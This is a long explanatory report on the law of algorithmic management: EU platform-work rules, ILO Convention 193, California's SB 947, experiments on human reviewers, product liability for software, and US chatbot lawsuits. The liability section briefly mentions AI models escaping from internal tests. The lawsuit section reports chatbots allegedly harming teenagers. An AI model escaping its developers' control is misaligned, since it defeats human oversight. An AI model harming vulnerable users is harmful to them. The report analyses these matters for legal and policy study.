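A platform can also use subcontractors to distance itself from its couriers. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) examines this practice in food delivery, where a courier may take orders from a platform's app while another company employs them. The directive requires countries to give such couriers the same level of protection as those who work for the platform directly, but it does not ban subcontracting. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers themselves.

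### Who met the deadline

The deadline for transposition was 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 member states met it, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian article based on the same count, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli had listed three the day before, without Lithuania.

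Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already have laws that give platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented some parts of the directive. About ten more countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published a timetable. France's labour minister had said in advance that France would be late. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing protections.

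The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has transposed it. A German court must interpret existing law in line with the directive where it can, but it cannot apply the presumption of employment as if it were German law. The worker might be able to claim damages from the state, but that would not help her get her account back quickly. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing the whistleblower directive late.

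### Software in ordinary workplaces

The directive applies only to platforms. It does not protect a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to set her targets, rate her speed and recommend her dismissal. Such software is common outside platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of the managers worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, and the average for the European countries surveyed was 79%. The survey counted tools for scheduling and for monitoring working time, so these figures do not show that most firms use software to dismiss people. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about whether the tools could be trusted.

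The article argues that workers need an explanation and a human review whenever software materially shapes a decision about their livelihood, whether or not they work through an app. It also takes seriously the objection that conventional workplaces differ: a warehouse worker usually has a supervisor she can speak to, perhaps a union representative, and a right to challenge an unfair dismissal, while a courier may have only the app. That is a good reason to adapt the rules to conventional workplaces, but it does not justify denying the employee specific protection, particularly if her supervisor follows the software's recommendations.

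Spain has extended one protection beyond platform workers. Its 2021 "Rider Law", passed after the Glovo ruling, presumes that delivery riders are employees. It also requires every company with a works council to inform the council about the rules behind any algorithm that affects working conditions or access to jobs. The council has no veto, but it can ask the questions that the Bologna judge had to ask before the software has penalised anyone.

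In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose an EU law on algorithmic management for all workplaces. Its recommendations resemble the Platform Work Directive. Employers would have to inform and consult workers about the systems they use, and could not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations. A human would have to make decisions such as dismissals and pay changes. The Commission must respond to the request but can refuse it if it gives reasons.

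The Commission began consulting employers and unions that same month on a wider Quality Jobs Act, rather than simply adopting the Parliament's text. The act would cover algorithmic management, among other subjects, and the Commission planned to propose it by the end of 2026. The description of the Commission's overview of the subject, *Future of Work in Europe*, refers to "algorithmic management guidance", which would not bind employers. In early December 2026 the EU still had no general law on algorithmic management. A proposal alone would not change that quickly, since the Platform Work Directive took five years to go from the Commission's draft to the transposition deadline.

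BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act already regulate these systems and that another law would add cost and confusion. The AI Act's coming duty to notify workers partly supports this argument, but neither law requires a person to take every dismissal decision. European unions want a dedicated directive partly for this reason and partly to gain a right to negotiate over the software before an employer introduces it. The GDPR mostly gives rights to individuals, who may not know that colleagues have the same complaint.

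### A treaty with softer rules

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the vote was 406 to 8. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and the United Kingdom abstained.

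The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026) requires countries to classify workers mainly by how they actually work and are paid. It contains no presumption of employment. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that it does not prohibit self-employment. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification.

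The convention's rules on software are weaker than the EU's. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or generate decisions, and must explain significant adverse decisions in writing on request. Workers can also ask for a review, with "appropriate human involvement", when a platform withholds pay or closes their account. In the EU, a person must decide before the account closes, whereas under the convention a person may first become involved after the worker has lost the income and complained. According to a critique in Bot Populi, platforms also need not disclose what the algorithm is meant to achieve, what categories of data it uses or what part people play in its decisions. Negotiators had planned a recommendation with more detailed guidance, but ran out of time.

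Human Rights Watch reports that in the negotiations, employers' representatives and a few governments wanted more flexible and less prescriptive rules, while unions and most governments wanted stronger ones. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Historic victory for platform workers* welcomed the treaty for recognising that platforms "shape, organise and govern" work and do not simply connect people. The Spanish and British judges had decided essentially the same about Glovo and Uber.

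### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has come closer than the EU to a rule for ordinary employees. Its legislature first passed a "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 7) in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. HR Dive quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". That bill covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

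Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned with a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer cannot use a result that the person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the software used.

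Sen. Jerry McNerney says in his office's press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around." Unlike Workday, McNerney uses the tool framing to justify a duty on employers to ensure that AI remains only a tool. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads the union federation that sponsored the bill, argues in the same release that no human being should lose a job to an algorithm.

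Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) objects that the bill targets low-risk uses of software. It is hard to see dismissals as low-risk, but the word "disciplinary" could also cover a minor written warning, and a person would then have to corroborate each warning based primarily on software.

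Employers may find the duty lighter than it sounds. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers before Newsom signed the bill, suggests that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, witness interviews and similar material. The act lists these only as examples and also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the software's result. If a tracking system wrongly records a warehouse worker as idle for two hours because her scanner lost its connection, a manager who checks the same data will find two idle hours and corroborate the mistake. Asking her supervisor would probably reveal the error.

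Employees cannot sue under the act. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and these officials can also seek other remedies in court. An employer that dismissed 100 people without a human check would face $50,000 in civil penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation. Once an official shows that the employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is the act's most useful feature, because the employer holds the records of what the manager looked at.

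| | EU Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention No. 193 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers ordinary employees | No | No | Yes |
| Covers self-employed platform workers | Yes, for most rules on software | Yes | No |
| Human role in ending the work | A person must take the decision | Appropriate involvement in a review on request | A person must corroborate a decision based primarily on software |
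| Position in early December 2026 | Four countries transposed it on time | Binds only countries that ratify it | Law, effective 1 July 2027 |

California's coverage is almost the reverse of the EU's. An earlier version of SB 947 included independent contractors, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and restricted decisions to "deactivate" them. The legislature then replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to deactivation. App-based drivers in California are mostly contractors under Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020 after the platforms campaigned for it. From July 2027, SB 947 will require a supermarket that wants to dismiss a cashier because of a software score to have a person corroborate the score, but it will not require the same of a ride-hailing company that closes a driver's account.

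## What human reviewers do in practice

A supermarket manager who must corroborate a software score under California's SB 947 can protect the cashier only by noticing when the score is wrong. The GDPR and the EU AI Act also rely on human reviewers' judgement. Several experiments give reason to doubt that judgement, at least under the conditions in which many reviewers work.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, such as rejecting a good applicant because the software gave a low score, and errors of omission, such as a payroll clerk overlooking an unpaid shift because the system did not flag it. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute.

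### Choosing from a biased shortlist

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 American adults who screened CVs online for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth man's CV described experience for a different job, so anyone who chose him was probably not reading carefully.

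The first round had no AI. In the other three, participants saw recommendations that the researchers had set in advance. Some were balanced between the groups, some moderately favoured one group, and some recommended only that group. The researchers based the moderate bias on what they had measured in real language models. For the better-paid jobs, these were the estimated chances that a participant chose more white candidates than others:

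| Recommendations | Chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes chose very differently after seeing them.

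The study's design made deference easy, so this is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Because the four main candidates were equally good, participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, and using it to break a tie was a sensible way to save time. The discrimination appears only when many people break ties in the same direction. The participants were also not professional recruiters. Wilson and colleagues discarded 15% of the rounds because participants had chosen the unqualified man, whom the AI never recommended, so the remaining results come from the more careful rounds.

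### Professionals who knew about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test on people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers within a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose somebody who had done well.

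About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning made no measurable difference. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

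Yet these professionals did not follow the software blindly. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. The AI could still turn a slight preference for women into a slight preference for men because its influence, though weak, always pointed the same way.

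Compared with the American participants, the professionals had money at stake, more detailed grades and applicants who differed in relevant ways, any of which might explain why they deferred less. But reviewers did not remove the software's bias in either experiment, and they sometimes added their own. Germans preferred German applicants, Italians preferred Italian ones, and some reviewers overrode the fair AI to choose the sort of person they liked. The Commission proposed human oversight as one of the AI Act's main safeguards, but its own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

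### Forty-eight seconds per application

Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, but that figure does not show how long the reviews lasted.

Suppose the retailer's software processes 600 applications a day and one recruiter has eight hours to check them. That leaves 48 seconds per application if the recruiter takes no breaks. Participants in the Washington experiment had the same average, with four minutes for five CVs.

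An adult who reads about 240 words a minute gets through roughly 190 words in that time. If opening the file and recording a decision take ten seconds, that leaves time for about 150 words, perhaps a fifth of a two-page CV. The recruiter could confirm that an applicant has a required licence or has managed staff before, but could not read the covering letter, find out whether a gap in employment had lowered the score, or compare the application with those that passed.

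Spending four minutes on each application would take 40 hours, so the retailer would need five recruiters instead of one. It might reasonably object that this defeats the purpose of buying the software. The retailer could instead spend four minutes on each of 60 randomly chosen rejections, which would take half a day. If one rejection in 20 is a mistake, the sample should contain about three mistakes, enough to suggest that something is wrong. But about 27 other people rejected by mistake that day would be outside the sample, and the retailer could help them only by reviewing the remaining rejections.

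More time per application would also do little to help recruiters detect age discrimination, because a single application does not show how older applicants fared as a group.

### The nearest human

If the retailer's software turns out to have discriminated, people will ask why the recruiter approved the rejections. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names his position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

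Her best-known example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The plane's computers also stopped preventing control inputs that would cause a stall, in which the wings no longer generate enough lift. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The usual remedy is to point the nose down, and the pilots had time to do it.

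Parts of the design made recovery harder. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning went silent. Each time a pilot began to correct the angle, the computer accepted the reading again and the warning returned, as if he had made a mistake. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

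American news coverage focused on the pilots' loss of control, although the official French report also listed poor training and confusing feedback from the plane's systems. Airbus knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this plane. Elish also points to decades of automation that had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand. Regulators certified an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, which left only the pilot to blame.

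On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Airways reports that the judges cited the known risk of icing and the pilots' inadequate training. Both companies said they would appeal.

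The verdict goes further than Elish, who accepted that the pilots made the fatal mistakes, but it does not refute her. She was writing about public perceptions and expected people to blame the operator soon after an accident, whereas it took 17 years to convict the companies.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The screen showed that the machine had not delivered the dose, so the technicians had no way of knowing otherwise, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents. Elish's comparison suggests that people blame an operator who appears to have had a chance to intervene. An "approve" button gives the recruiter such a chance, at least on paper, so adding a human reviewer to satisfy the law may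 also create somebody to blame.

A recruiter would probably face blame from his employer. The retailer remains responsible to the applicant under discrimination and data protection law, but it can discipline him for carelessness and tell the public that an employee failed to follow its procedures. Doctors are more exposed to legal claims, because patients can often sue them personally for their decisions.

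### Doctors who disagree with the AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In the case of a patient with a brain bleed, participants sided with the patient just over 56% of the time when the story did not mention AI, 50% of the time when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% of the time when the AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

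Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI gets everything right. Hospitals could counter that assumption by measuring and recording error rates, which they would need anyway to know when to trust the software.

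Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied treatment instead of diagnosis. They repeated an American experiment from 2021 and extended it to Germany, where judges usually rely on medical experts whom the court appoints. In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer suffered harm after a doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. An AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 American adults were as follows:

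| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, participants rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. In Germany, the AI's support made a significant difference among the 248 physicians only for the nonstandard dose, and among the 1,358 other adults only for the standard dose. The differences are modest, and every group considered the doctor's decision more reasonable than not.

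Tacconelli and colleagues find the results reassuring, because they suggest that fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from using AI. But the results are a concern for anyone who wants doctors to supervise the AI, because a doctor who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit has a reason to follow it, particularly when it recommends standard care. Jurors also see only the overrides that went badly, since nobody sues when a doctor overrules the AI and the patient recovers.

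*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment in which Bernstein's team tested whether a doctor's routine could reduce the blame. The 282 participants again considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Penn State, they were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, than against one who read it both before and after. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* explains that the researchers expect the extra reading to reduce automation bias as well, since the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only participants' opinions, and the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions of the case, so the extra reading did not help the patient.

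### Whether requiring a reviewer makes things worse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by public bodies. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations, and when they override the software, they often make the decision worse or less fair. The requirement also does harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency that might have hesitated to let an unreliable algorithm decide who receives a benefit can justify adopting it by saying that an official makes the final decision. When the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

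The experiment with Italian and German professionals supports the first part of this argument. The claim that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems is harder to test, because it requires knowing what they would have done without the rules. But the incentive is real, since the companies in the Uber and SCHUFA cases both pointed to human decision-makers to argue that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them.

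Defenders of human review can reply that Green describes badly organised oversight, and that reviewers would do better with more time, real authority, better tools and checks on their work. Gaudeul and colleagues propose several such changes, based partly on interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals and a workshop with 14 experts. The professionals wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which suggests that a reviewer's formal authority means little if the employer wants a different answer. The experiments support some of the proposed conditions better than others.

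| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More time | Neither hiring experiment compared short reviews with long ones. |
| Authority to override | Insufficient alone. The professionals made the final choice, and the software still influenced them. |
| Warning reviewers about bias | No measurable benefit among the professionals. |
| Bias training | Weak. American participants who first took a test of unconscious associations made about 13% more choices that went against racial stereotypes, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. |
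| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Mock jurors blamed the doctor less. The effect on accuracy is unknown. |
| Feedback, and monitoring of overrides | Professionals and experts recommended these, but the experiment did not test them. |
| Fairer software | Removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. |

The clearest improvement came from changing the software, which supports Green's argument. He would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed reviewers could do their job. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. This would move much of the responsibility from the official who reviews the algorithm's output to the managers who chose the system.

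Green's proposal is designed for governments, and a retailer is unlikely to put its hiring software to a public vote. Keeping human reviewers alongside institutional checks also makes sense, because reviewers can catch mistakes that statistics miss. For example, the warehouse worker whose scanner lost its connection could tell a manager why she seemed idle. The hiring experiments did not test this kind of review, since participants saw only what was on the screen and could not question the applicants.

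A private employer could still adopt the requirement for evidence. Wiles and colleagues planted errors in documents to see how many of the errors managers would find. The retailer could do the same by adding 20 strong applications with wrongly low scores to the recruiter's overnight list. If he caught only two, the retailer would know that his approval was almost no safeguard, and it would be hard to blame him for the next mistake.

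## Product liability for software and AI

When a reviewer had no real chance of catching a mistake, the injured person may do better to sue the company that made the software. Product liability is the main form of strict liability, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. It has applied to exploding bottles and faulty brakes for decades, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. The EU has just settled that question, and American courts are still deciding it case by case.

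### Software as a product in the EU

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The preamble in the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly mentions AI systems and treats providers under the AI Act as manufacturers. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on another company's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this covers firms that sell AI agents under their own brand.

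The new rules originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December", and the old rules to products sold before that date, so neither covered a product launched on the day itself. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this mistake by moving the new rules' starting date one day earlier.

Like the Platform Work Directive, this one depends on national laws. Germany has passed its law (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Austrian government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so an injured Austrian may have to rely on the older law for a while.

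The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Januschewsky, who builds software, doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's website. He is probably right, because the directive treats supply in the course of business as commercial even when nobody pays. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into its product is liable for defects in that software.

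### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the injured person hoped for. Software that translates badly may be useless without being defective in this sense.

Suppose an AI system controls the heating in an elderly man's house and uses his movements to learn when nobody is at home. One January he spends two days in bed with flu. The system infers that the house is empty and turns off the heating, and he ends up in hospital with hypothermia.

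A court would consider how the company presented the system, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it was meant for users with particular needs, such as older people. It would also have to consider the system's ability to learn after the sale. A warning in the manual to check the heating during illness would not be enough, because under the preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The company must also allow for predictable misuse, such as a user forgetting to tell the system that he is at home.

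Under the 1985 directive, the company could have argued that the system worked properly when sold in October and that any defect arose later. The new directive mostly removes this defence while the software remains under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer can therefore be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide one needed for safety, although the directive itself does not require companies to issue updates. If the man carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the harm, a court could reduce his compensation.

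Other people's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a hacker exploited a security flaw to turn off the heating, the manufacturer would still owe the man the full amount, although it could try to recover money from the hacker. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so he could claim the full amount from either the manufacturer of the controller or the supplier of a defective AI model inside it. Companies cannot exclude his rights in their terms of service.

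A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it back on the market, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or increases the risk. An electrician who replaces a sensor with the same model has not substantially modified the product, but a company that adapts the heating controller to manage an oxygen machine almost certainly has. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect.

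According to the preamble, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, and the law then treats the product as newly supplied. This should bring some older software under the new rules. It also restarts the period, normally ten years, after which the manufacturer is no longer liable.

### Evidence and presumptions

The man has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but the company holds the evidence about the software. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can require the company to put technical records into an understandable form. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them, and they must respect legal privilege. Bias tests like the ones Workday withheld in the Mobley case might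 therefore stay secret in Europe too.

The directive also sets out when a court presumes what the injured person would otherwise have to prove:

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
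| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The second one connects product liability to regulation, since the preamble applies it to products that lack legally required logging. The last one matters most for AI because the preamble lists machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proving the claim is difficult.

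The man could probably use the last presumption, since the logs might record that the system turned off the heating but not why it inferred that the house was empty. But he must still show that a defect is likely. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely", so courts in different countries may set different standards. Nicolas expects that judges will have to clarify when software errors justify compensation.

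### Why the shop manager gets nothing

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage no longer applies. If an AI agent told to free up space on a laptop deletes the owner's family photographs, the owner can now claim the cost of recovering them. National law determines whether the owner can also get compensation for losing them permanently. Files used even partly for work are not covered.

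ActuIA notes that the directive covers harm to people but not purely financial loss. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The café owner whose AI agent ordered 20,000 paper cups could not claim under the directive either.

The shop manager is in the same position, because her lost chance of a salary is a purely economic loss and the preamble expressly excludes discrimination as a ground for liability by itself. She would get nothing even if she could prove from the vendor's own logs that its software marked down applicants over 50. If the rejection had caused a recognised psychiatric illness, the directive would cover that kind of damage, but she would still need to show that the software was unsafe. A court may well find unfair hiring software unlawful but not unsafe.

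One reason for the exclusion is that product liability developed to deal with accidents. Another is that a manufacturer cannot easily insure against every disappointed customer's lost income. Discrimination law also already protects job applicants, but in Europe her discrimination claim would normally be against the retailer, so the vendor that wrote the scoring instructions might never have to answer to her.

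### The directive the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people in her position. It would have applied only to claims based on fault and let national law decide which losses count, so it could have covered lost income and discrimination.

The proposal had two main parts. The first would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, and presume a breach of duty if the company refused. The second would have let a court presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output if the claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, a reasonable likelihood that the breach had influenced the output, and harm resulting from the output.

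If the shop manager had shown that the vendor failed to examine its training data for age bias, as the AI Act will require from December 2027, the court could have presumed that this failure led to her low score. The vendor would then have had to prove otherwise. She would still have had to prove that she was denied the interview because of the score. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, so the directive would have helped her mainly by giving her access to the vendor's evidence.

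The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued about whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI systems to phone chargers, whose manufacturers have to pay when a charger explodes.

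The Product Liability Directive already covers an AI system that injures somebody, so the comparison with chargers is not the best argument for a new law. The gap is in harms that chargers do not cause, such as an unfair rejection. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation.

Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so the directive could fail to cover a model that escapes from an internal test. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents of this kind and discusses the consequences of the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, another Socialist member.

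### Product, service or speech in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, which usually defines a product as a tangible object sold for use or consumption. Service providers are normally liable only for carelessness. A company sued over software can therefore argue that it provides a service, or that the plaintiff's complaint is really about words. The second argument also raises the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to penalise speech, including through lawsuits.

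In a 1991 case, two people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished earlier rulings that aeronautical charts are products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be one. A chatbot is difficult to classify under this reasoning because it is software that, like a book, conveys ideas in text.

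The first major test of product liability for a chatbot was a Florida lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to the company, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that played fictional characters. Garcia alleged defects such as inadequate age checks and chatbots designed to seem like real people.

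In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. She wrote that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable for supplying a component.

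The distinction between design and content is useful but hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A chatbot's romantic message to a child is content, but the developer's training and settings also make such a message likely. The court did not have to resolve this, because it ruled at the same early stage as Judge Lin did in her 2024 ruling on Workday. Character Technologies and Google then agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

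In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, brought similar claims over ChatGPT in a California state court. They allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This defence treats ChatGPT as a tool and attributes the harm to the user's misuse of it. Under product liability law, however, misuse generally protects a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company with many teenage users will struggle to show that a distressed teenager's conversations were unforeseeable.

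The Raine case appears not to have reached trial, and no jury seems to have decided a chatbot death case yet. The closest verdict came in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers, too, focused on how the companies designed the apps rather than on what other users posted.

More claims against OpenAI have followed. According to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, another mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI the same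 week, with largely the same text. They compare many of the states' allegations to those Meta settled in August.

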